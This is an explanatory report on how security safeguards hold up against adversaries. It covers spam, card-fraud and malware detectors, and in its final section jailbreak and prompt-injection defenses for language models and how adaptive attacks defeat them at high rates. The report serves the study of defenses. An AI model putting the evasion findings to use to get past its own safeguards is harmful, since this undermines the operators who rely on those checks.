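The best measurement of spam's profits comes from Kanich and colleagues, who infiltrated a network of hijacked computers for their 2008 study *Spamalytics*. They changed the links in some of its spam so that buyers reached a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. About 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth around $2,700, or about $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price for sending spam of just under $80 per million, about ten times as much. A spammer could profit only by sending far more cheaply, for example from his own network.

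Such small revenues limit how much anyone will spend on evasion. A new trick that doubled sales from a campaign like this one would be worth at most another $2,700, so a spammer might look for one for a few days but would not hire a team. A trick that works against a large provider can earn more. Goodman and colleagues write that a provider such as Hotmail might receive more than a billion spam messages a day. At the same revenue per message, those would bring in about $7,800 a day. A trick that doubled this for a week could earn over $50,000, shared among everyone who used it. This may be why spammers beat new defenses at Hotmail within a week but left a public SpamAssassin rule working for a year. Traders likewise ignore a mispricing when trading on it would cost more than it would earn.

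Josten and Weis estimate that rewriting costs 0.17 cents per message, more than 200 times the revenue per message in the campaign Kanich and colleagues studied. A seller of cheap pills would therefore have to send each version to many people. But providers look for near-identical messages, so heavy reuse makes a version easier to catch. Cheaper models would ease this constraint.

Fraud that takes more from each victim can support a larger budget. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested emails that a model tailored to each of 7,700 participants, using information from automated web searches. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and personalization added very little cost. When each delivered message is worth more, scammers can justify more effort to get it past the filter.

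Defenders can also cut spammers' revenue. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the websites it advertised and bought goods from them to see who handled the money. Three banks processed the payments for 95 percent of the advertised drugs, replica goods and software. A spammer can replace a blocked web address cheaply and almost at once, but opening a new merchant account involves fees, checks and days or weeks of delay. If card companies and banks close these accounts, each delivered message earns less, so getting past a filter becomes less profitable. Thieves who use phishing to steal passwords don't need a merchant account, so this remedy works mainly against spam that sells something.

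## Payment fraud detection

A fraudulent payment that gets past a bank's detector is worth far more than a spam message that gets past a filter. In 2025 the average fraudulent online, telephone or mail-order purchase on a British card was worth £132, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the banking industry body UK Finance. Thieves can therefore justify putting in more effort than spammers can. Banks also learn of their mistakes more slowly than mail providers do.

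### How a card payment gets its score

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modeled on an industrial partner's. The payment terminal first checks the PIN and the balance. Simple rules written by investigators then block the most obvious frauds. More careful scoring starts only after a payment has passed both checks and gone through, so it mainly helps stop the thief's next payment.

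To score a payment, the system adds context from the customer's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. A handwritten rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made within an hour of another payment on a different continent. A statistical model also estimates the probability of fraud from all the features together. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the estimates of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the payment. Only about 0.2 percent of payments were fraudulent, so they trained each tree on all the known frauds and a similar number of randomly chosen genuine payments.

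Investigators phone the owners of the highest-scoring cards, and they can check only about 100 cards a day. The larger of the study's two datasets has about 185,000 payments a day, of which about 440 are fraudulent. Suppose a detector caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the genuine payments. It would raise about 400 correct alerts and 1,850 false ones, far more than the investigators could handle. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judged a model by its card precision:

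card precision = fraudulent cards found / cards checked

The phone calls produce labels within a day, but only for cards that the model has already flagged. The other labels come from customers who dispute a charge. If nobody disputes a payment within perhaps a month, the company assumes it was genuine. A new kind of fraud that scores low never reaches the investigators, so the only fraud labels for it come from these late disputes.

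### Recent labels and an unchanged model

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared several ways of updating the model, using 22 million online payments from late 2013 and 55 million from August 2014 to May 2015. The figures below are the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day, in the version where the late labels arrived after 15 days.

| Model | 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
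| Average of the investigator and late-label models | 38 | 38 |
| Investigators' labels only | 35 | 36 |
| All labels, as if known at once | 27 | 31 |
| Investigators' and late labels pooled | 25 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 24 | 24 |
| Trained once and never updated | 20 | 23 |

The best method trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the labels that arrived late, then averaged their two probabilities. A payment needed a high probability from both models to reach the top of the list. Pooling the labels worked much worse, because the few thousand from investigators had little influence among millions of others. The investigators' labels were even more useful than a full set of recent labels, probably because they cover the payments near the top of the list that are hard to rank.

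In a test of up to nine months, the unchanged model found only one fewer fraudulent card a day than the model that kept retraining on labels that arrived late. In a 2013 test of up to four months, it found four fewer a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that the unchanged model outperformed the retrained one, but their averages show the opposite, which also fits their conclusion that fraud patterns drift.

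A 15-day delay reduced detection by more than the months without updates did in 2014–15 (seven cards against one) and by slightly less in 2013 (three against four). Performance on the larger dataset therefore looks more like a quick drop to a floor than a steady decline. Some of the early drop may be an artifact, because the researchers kept later payments on cards that a bank would already have blocked. Although they removed card numbers, a model with recent labels could still recognize a repeated fraud.

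The experiment can't show how fast a fixed detector fails once thieves study it. The researchers replayed old payments, so thieves had no chance to try something else after the unchanged model refused a payment. Like Martins da Cruz and Cormack's test of aging spam filters, this experiment mostly measured drift. The averages also don't show how precision changed as the model aged, and the daily figures rose and fell mainly with the amount of fraud. The researchers didn't freeze their best model, so the gap of 15 to 18 cards between it and the unchanged one combines the effects of age and of having investigators' labels.

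### Why defenders hide what triggered a block

A refused payment gives the thief information, which a replayed dataset cannot capture. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), described how this works on a social network, where phishers take over accounts and use them to send links to the victims' friends. The three Facebook engineers divided the contest into four phases:

1. Attack: the phisher operates, and nobody has noticed.
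2. Detect: Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
3. Defense: the response works, and the phisher has not yet realized it.
4. Mutate: the phisher has realized it and is looking for a way around.

The cycle then starts again. The phisher does damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tries to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

Hiding the response lengthens the Defense phase. Facebook might let a suspected phisher see his own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so that he keeps sending them for nothing. This delays him but doesn't stop him, because he can discover that his messages aren't arriving by checking from a second account. Hiding which signal gave him away should also lengthen the Mutate phase. If he knows that the subject line triggered the block, he can rewrite it, but if it could have been any of ten things, he may have to test them one by one and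 lose an account each time.

Facebook also tries to rely on signals that are hard for attackers to change. In one case, it filtered phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, and the phishers responded by inserting punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used network addresses and users' spam reports, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through hijacked computers and proxies around the world. Stein and colleagues write that this attack was stopped but that similar ones happen all the time.

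Speed can matter more than accuracy in detecting attacks. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a false-positive rate of 2 percent today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than 1 percent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In the one attack they plot hour by hour, Facebook detected the phishing in hour 8, after it had begun to grow rapidly, and the volume then fell. Stein and colleagues explain what determines a safeguard's lifetime but don't measure it, because they give no typical length for the Defense or Mutate phases.

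### Chip cards in the United Kingdom

The chip on a payment card is an extreme example of a signal that is hard to fake. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it has a working card, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. Chips made payments in shops more secure but did not change online or telephone payments, so their introduction is a natural experiment in how thieves respond when one type of fraud becomes harder.

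According to the trade publication Electronic Payments International, card issuers in Europe paid for counterfeit fraud until 2005, when the rules changed to make the merchant pay if someone used a counterfeit magnetic stripe at a terminal that couldn't read the chip. The table compares British card fraud in the first halves of 2004 and 2005, in millions of pounds. The figures come from APACS, then the UK payments association, as reported by the legal publisher i-law and Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005).

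| Type of fraud | First half of 2004 | First half of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 66.1 | 45.6 |
| Online, telephone and mail order | 70.2 | 90.6 |
| All other | 116.3 | 83.2 |
| Total | 252.6 | 219.4 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by £20.5 million and remote fraud rose by £20.4 million. APACS concluded that chips had forced fraudsters online. The close match doesn't prove this, because remote fraud would have grown anyway as people shopped online more. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) puts online shopping at £6.6 billion in 2001 and £41.2 billion in 2008, an average growth of 30 percent a year. Remote fraud grew by 29 percent in the year to early 2005, so if the rate of fraud stayed constant, the growth in online shopping could account for nearly all of the increase, even if no counterfeiters changed their methods.

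Between 2001 and 2008, losses to remote fraud rose by 243 percent while online shopping rose by 524 percent, so the loss per pound spent online fell by about 45 percent. The true fall was probably smaller, because the losses include fraud on telephone and mail orders, which are missing from the sales figures. Australia later had a similar pattern, with online purchases growing by about 140 percent in four years and remote fraud by 67 percent, according to the industry body AusPayNet (2014). Neither comparison rules out displacement, because the rate might have fallen further if no counterfeiters had moved online.

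The evidence that thieves moved abroad is stronger. They could still copy the stripe on a British card and use the copy in a country without chip terminals. ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* reports that 39 percent of losses on British cards in 2007 occurred abroad, and by 2008 such losses had nearly doubled in two years. Electronic Payments International puts counterfeit fraud in 2008 at £169.8 million. That is above the rate of early 2004, and most of it came from such copies.

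That route closed as other countries adopted chips. UK Finance puts counterfeit losses at £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in both 2021 and 2025. Losses halved about every 3.6 years up to 2016, then about every 1.7 years until 2021, and then stopped falling. The remaining fraud takes place mostly in countries without chip terminals. These losses form a decay curve for a weakness, the old magnetic stripe, and the rate of decay depended on how fast merchants replaced their terminals.

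The chip's own protection shows no such decay after two decades, though it isn't strictly a fixed safeguard, because banks replace cards every few years and can improve the chips. Chips nearly eliminated one kind of fraud, but total losses on British cards were about the same in 2025 (£594.9 million) as in 2008 (£609.9 million).

### Chip cards in the United States

American card networks made the same change on October 1, 2015. Chip payments then rose from under 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) measured the first year of the change.

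| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, partly because remote spending grew by about 11 percent. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth would have added $0.37 billion of fraud, about a third of the increase. The other $0.80 billion came from a higher fraud rate, and is close to the $0.77 billion by which in-person fraud fell. If the rate rose only because thieves moved from shops to remote fraud, they account for about two-thirds of the increase.

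But the rate was already rising before the change, and that earlier trend gives a rough baseline. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that the remote rate for debit cards rose by $6.44 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, or about $2.15 a year. In the first year of chips it rose by $3.11. If the old trend had continued, about $0.96 of that rise would be above the trend, and displacement would explain roughly a fifth of the increase in remote debit fraud. The estimate is loose because the two surveys used different methods.

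Longer-running data from the Kansas City Fed support this. On one type of debit network, the remote fraud rate rose from $2.10 per $10,000 in 2013 to $8.50 in 2015, mostly or entirely before the change in liability. It rose by less than $3 over the next two years and then fell. The bank found no significant increase in remote debit fraud after the move to chips and suggests that thieves had little reason to switch. Displacement therefore explains at most about two-thirds of the first-year increase, and perhaps very little of it. Most of the evidence that it explains very little comes from debit cards, but credit cards accounted for more than two-thirds of remote fraud.

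### British losses in 2025

British banks and card companies recorded £1.28 billion of payment fraud in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, in a record 4.06 million cases. This total depends on both how much thieves try to steal and how much the banks stop. If a detector keeps stopping 70 percent of attempted fraud by value while attempts double, losses also double, even though the detector is as good as before.

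By UK Finance's estimates, the industry prevented 69 percent of attempted card fraud in 2025, up from 61 percent in 2016. Losses per £100 spent on cards fell from about 14 pence in 2004 to 8.4 pence in 2016 and 5.7 pence in 2025. The defense as a whole has therefore improved, but these figures don't show how long any one detector lasts, because they combine many banks' models, rules and passcodes, which the banks keep updating. They also omit the genuine payments that banks blocked by mistake.

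One-time passcodes come closer to a test of a single safeguard. A bank texts the customer a code to enter before an online purchase goes through, so stolen card details alone are not enough. Remote card fraud fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, then rose to £424 million in 2025 as the number of cases grew by half. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes, and the consumer group Which? concludes that such checks deterred criminals only briefly. The passcodes still seem to limit the damage, since UK Finance credits them with lowering the average loss per case. Growth in online shopping would also raise the fraud totals, so the totals don't measure how much protection the passcodes lost.

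Some criminals don't need stolen credentials because they persuade the victim to make the payment. Losses to such scams rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million. Banks can catch some of them by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer entered. Scams that depend on a false account name have fallen from over half of these losses in 2020 to under a quarter. But a name check doesn't help when the victim means to pay what turns out to be a fake investment firm, and losses to investment scams rose by 40 percent, to £221.5 million. Labels arrive even later than in card fraud because victims may take years to realize what happened, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from earlier scams.

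### Fraud assisted by AI

Criminals are using generative AI, but the evidence on how much payment fraud it causes is thin. In *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, Tennant (2026) attributes the growing scale and sophistication of British fraud largely to AI without measuring its effect. The strongest claims in UK Finance's report come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology. The companies describe criminals using faked video to open accounts and report that scam attempts rose by 62 percent in 2025 at nine British institutions, but they don't estimate how many of those attempts involved AI.

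Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* gives a less alarming account, based on anecdotes from firms that handle payments made directly from bank accounts. The firms say fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, and they still see manipulation of customers as its main cause.

AI could raise losses without making any detector less accurate. The experiment with personalized phishing showed that a language model can get many more people to click. If the thieves then spend the stolen money in the usual way, a model that scores payments would catch the same share of fraudulent payments as before, but more would get through because there would be more of them. Payments are harder to catch when a fake investment firm persuades customers to make them from their own devices, because they may look like the customers' normal activity.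 Separating an increase in fraud from a drop in detector accuracy would require testing one fixed detector on frauds with and without AI, and none of these industry figures come from such a test.

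## Malware detectors

Malware researchers often train a detector once and then score it, unchanged, month by month. Unlike the card-fraud averages, their results show how a fixed safeguard decays. Researchers can run these tests because AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated Android apps. The labels come from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of commercial antivirus products.

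Many of the tests use Drebin, a detector from 2014. It inspects an app without running it and notes features such as a request to use the camera or a call to a sensitive system function. Each feature has a weight, and Drebin flags the app if the total is high enough.

### Why random splits inflate accuracy

Researchers often train a detector on most of their apps, chosen at random, and test it on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts a few members of almost every family into the training data, including families that first appeared at the end of the period the data covers. This makes their relatives in the test set easy to detect. In real use, the detector would have to catch those families without any examples of them in its training data.

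Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference with 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. They scored detectors by F1, the same measure as in the test on AI-written phishing, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Drebin scored 0.91 with shuffled data but 0.58 when it was trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from the next two years. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

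The share of malware in the test can also distort the score. Suppose a detector catches half of all malware and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 50 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.51. If 900 are malicious, the same detector flags 450 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.66. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from a test with 86 percent malware. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require a realistic share of malware in the test, training data older than all the test data, and harmless and malicious apps from the same months. Without the last rule, a detector might learn to tell old apps from new ones.

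### Area Under Time

To summarize a decay curve in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced Area Under Time (AUT). For a performance score f measured at N successive times, it is

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Each term is the average of two neighboring scores, and AUT is the average of those terms. A detector that scored 1 every time would have an AUT of 1. The table gives invented scores for two detectors.

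| Test | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Detector A's four interval averages are 0.80, 0.625, 0.475 and 0.30, and detector B's are 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. Both average 0.55, but A is nearly useless by the end and still getting worse, while B stops declining by the second test. A is the better choice for an operator who plans to replace the detector after the third test, and B is better for one who can never replace it.

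AUT also gives every period the same weight, however few apps it contains. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, gives the example of a detector that scores 0 on a period with 2 samples and 0.8 on another with 100. The plain average is 0.4, but weighting by the number of samples gives 0.78.

### Four years without an update

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They used the 2014 apps to train Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, and tested both on apps from the following 48 months. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84, but over the four years their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. The table gives AUTs for selected three-month periods.

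| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10–12 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 34–36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Drebin first fell below half of its starting score just after two years. A constant half-life of two years would put its average in the fourth year at about 0.23, but the actual figure was 0.39, the same as in the third year. Its score had not reached a floor, however, because the quarterly figures dropped from 0.55 to 0.14 at the very end. By this measure, Drebin finished below a program that flags every app, which would score about 0.18 when 10 percent of apps are malware.

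For the first two years, the aging detectors' recall fell while their precision held steady, so they missed more malware but their alarms were about as reliable as before. The neural network had seemed the more durable design after two years of testing, but its lead disappeared over four years.

### What retraining restored

Kan and colleagues then compared ways of slowing the decay. One was to set aside the apps the detector was least sure about, for a person to check. Another was to have experts label a fraction of each month's apps, again those the detector was least sure about, and retrain the detector on them.

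| Method | Apps set aside or labeled | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Set aside uncertain apps | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Label 1% a month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label 25% a month | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labeling 1 percent of the apps restored nearly half as much as labeling all of them. That took about 42 labels a month, and by one estimate an average company could manage 80 a day. An app store would find it harder. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play, so labeling 1 percent of them would take up to 100 labels a day.

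The timing in these results is also somewhat optimistic. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, so an operator who relied on them would face delays, much as a bank does when it waits for customers to dispute a charge.

### Newer apps and newer detectors

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) followed fixed detectors for longer, using about a million apps from 2013 to 2025. The detector that performed best on the earliest data, a decision-tree method called LightGBM, was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. It caught 98 percent of malware from those two years, 49 percent from 2016–2017 and 36 percent from 2018–2025. Its F1 score over the same periods fell from 0.97 to 0.59 and then 0.47. Performance dropped sharply in 2017 and partly recovered between 2019 and 2022.

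The last years in that average are unreliable. The collection has 46,355 malicious apps from 2020 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, and the average weights each year equally. A detector that caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of that year's 44,640 harmless apps would have an F1 of 0.09. Part of the late fall in F1 therefore comes from the shortage of malware in the data.

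Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a similar decline with 858,859 apps. LightGBM, trained only on apps from 2013, had an F1 of 0.92 in 2014, 0.40 in 2016–2017 and 0.36 from 2018 to 2025. Adding records of how apps behave when they run, and of how their functions call one another, raised the 2018–2025 figure to 0.48. But that is the best of several combinations, chosen after seeing the results, and an operator would have to choose before seeing them. The two studies share several authors and use the same archive, so neither independently confirms the other.

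Detectors for Windows programs seem to age more slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided a test period from June 2023 to December 2024 into four parts. The F1 score of EMBER, a standard detector, fell from 0.948 in the first part to 0.905 in the last. The score of the paper's own detector, which compares a program's code with known examples, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more gradually because Windows itself does. In their test, EMBER's score dropped at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately picked harder malware for that year.

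The detector that held up best over time is *Moirae* (2026), a team of AI agents that examines how an app behaves. It had no training on labeled malware for the task, and its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent on apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92 to 62 percent. The comparison may overstate Moirae's advantage, because AI models available in 2026 were probably trained on text about malware from those years, which would give it the same kind of advance knowledge that a random split gives a detector. Even so, its recall fell to about 77 percent in 2021, because some malware does nothing suspicious while under observation.

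### How much the curve depends on the data

A decay curve depends on the dataset as well as the detector. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on one year of apps and tested it on the next, using the dataset from the four-year test. Its AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 or 0.80, depending on the training year. They call variation due to the choice of years temporal luck. On a second dataset covering the same years, Drebin's AUT was between 0.85 and 0.91.

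Nearly all the harmless apps in the second dataset came from Google Play, and most of the malware came from another source, so a detector could score well by recognizing where an app came from. In a separate experiment, Drebin scored 0.90 when harmless and malicious apps came from different markets, but 0.08 when Chow and colleagues swapped the markets in the test.

The four-year test may also overstate how fast a fixed detector's protection fades in real use, because it dated each app by when its developer built it. Security companies told Chow and colleagues that old malware still circulates years after it first appears, and a fixed detector would recognize much of it. The low score in months 22 to 24 may be partly noise, because December 2016 contributed only 75 apps.

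### Ordinary drift and evasion

Malware would drift even if no criminal tried to disguise it, because Android gains new functions, developers adopt new tools, and malware authors use both. Haque and colleagues call the adaptive strategies of malware authors the most significant cause of drift, citing SoumniBot, a trojan that scrambles the file that lists an app's parts. But they do not measure how much of the decline these strategies cause.

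LightGBM's false alarms fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent of harmless apps, while the share of malware it missed rose from 2 to 64 percent. The share of malware that a fixed detector catches depends only on the malware it scans, so changes in harmless apps can't explain the rise in missed malware. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malware had. These changes may have caused few false alarms because an app that adopts new tools rarely gains features typical of old malware.

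According to earlier work that Chow and colleagues cite, new malware families were a major cause of drift in the four-year dataset. A criminal might write a new family to escape detection or to run a different scam. Haque and colleagues found ten families that appeared in every year of their data except 2025, and most of these had fairly stable features. This suggests that some criminals saw little need for constant disguise. But ten families out of 1,380 are hardly typical, and heavily rewritten malware may have received a new family name.

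The labels also miss the most successful evasion. These studies typically count an app as malware only if at least four antivirus products flag it, and as harmless only if none do. Malware that evades every product is therefore labeled harmless, and a detector that passes it is scored as correct. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt the second dataset with a threshold of two products instead of the original 15, another detector's AUT over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. The added apps were evidently harder to recognize, though some may have been harmless apps mislabeled as malware.

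None of these studies can separate evasion from ordinary drift, so adversaries' share of the rise in missed malware could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost all. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), research on drift measures the effect on detectors, while research on malware evolution studies the changes themselves. This division makes adversaries' share harder to estimate. An estimate would need something like the placebo in finance, such as a similar detector that criminals had no chance to study.

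Drebin may be close to such a placebo. It is an academic prototype, and criminals have more reason to test their malware against the antivirus products that people use. Some of the disguises that beat those products would also beat Drebin, but probably few attackers targeted it. Drebin lost half its score in about two years, but this is better evidence of how long a detector lasts when it is not the main target than of how long one lasts when attackers are trying to defeat it.

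## Jailbreak defenses proposed in research papers

Language models offer more direct evidence than Drebin of how safeguards hold up under deliberate attack, because researchers regularly study how other people's proposed defenses work and then try to defeat them. Most of the defenses they picked have failed, often almost completely. These tests measure how weak a defense is against expert attackers, but they show much less about how fast it weakens.

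### How the defenses work

Researchers have proposed defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or calendar entry. The model might then send an email the user never asked for.

Some defenses retrain the model. *StruQ* (2024) trains it to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it processes, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) does something similar for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content.

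Prompting defenses change the model's input without changing the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) marks outside text to indicate its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) adds a short string, found by automated search, that makes harmful answers less likely.

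A filter is a separate model that checks another model's inputs or outputs. Filters can make crude mistakes. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that two existing filters flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore", which is common in prompt injections.

Other detectors test how a model responds to the input. *MELON* (2025) runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model still takes the same actions, the instructions for them probably came from the outside text. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) has a second model repeat a secret word while it reads the input, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injected instructions.

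Some detectors read the protected model's internal activity. JBShield, for example, flags a request only if it finds two strong signals there, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed for the defense being tested. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defense works and changes the attack to get past it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is complete and limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do.

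A static test measures how well a defense handles attacks that people already use. The result is useful if most attackers copy their methods from the internet, but it doesn't show how the defense would hold up if skilled people targeted it. An adaptive test comes closer, but it can also make a defense look better than it is, because the testers may not have been good enough to break it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

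### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers learned much of this from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier misidentify them. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The inventors had claimed that all nine worked even against an attacker with full access to the model. Six failed completely and one partly. These seven had mostly made the classifier's errors harder for standard attack software to find, without removing them. One of the seven, PixelDefend, had a reported accuracy of 46 percent under attack, but only 9 percent in this test.

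The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, but their protection was limited. Under attack, one classifier identified 47 percent of images correctly, and the other identified only 15 percent even though its images were altered less. An ordinary classifier identifies about 95 percent of unaltered images correctly.

Researchers then began testing their own defenses more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defenses with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got past all 13 recent defenses they attacked, although the inventors of almost all 13 had run adaptive tests. Most of these defenses added no protection. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors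 had tried and used only well-known techniques.

Neither group of defenses was a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, though they reported on all of them. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with mathematical proofs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training and some defenses with proofs still withstand adaptive tests. But the proofs usually cover only tiny changes to an image, and adversarial training works poorly for large models.

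### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defenses: the eight training, prompting and trap-setting methods described above, and four filters. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, for example, rose from 2 percent in its inventors' static test to 96 percent.

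Two of the defenses had already passed their inventors' adaptive tests. *StruQ* reports security against a wide range of adaptive attacks written by people, and Liu and colleagues had trained DataSentinel specifically to catch adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses with an automated search that was allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. The table shows how seven of the defenses performed when added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It leaves out the eighth, Meta-SecAlign, because that is a separately trained model. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, since a defense that blocks everything is useless.

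| Defense | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

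The fixed attack was too weak to be a useful test, because it succeeded only 30 percent of the time with no defense. Against another model, GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded without a defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. Anyone who added a defense to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score whether or not the defense worked.

A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defense stops. MELON and PIGuard both stopped all of them in the static test, but in the adaptive test MELON stopped 11 percent and PIGuard 29 percent. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by almost half. The typical successful attack took 13 attempts with no defense, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

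Knowing the defense helped attackers, but most of their success on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, didn't depend on it. The search got past MELON 76 percent of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. The effect of disclosure, in the sense used earlier for trading strategies, was therefore 19 percentage points.

### The human competition

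Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The participants did not know which defenses they might face, but they beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69 percent. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

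A defense that loses such a contest can still make attacks much harder. When participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. On one setting of GPT-5, though, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it. Even at a 0.4 percent success rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The defense is therefore worth having for an operator who can tolerate an occasional failure, but worth much less if a single success would be a disaster.

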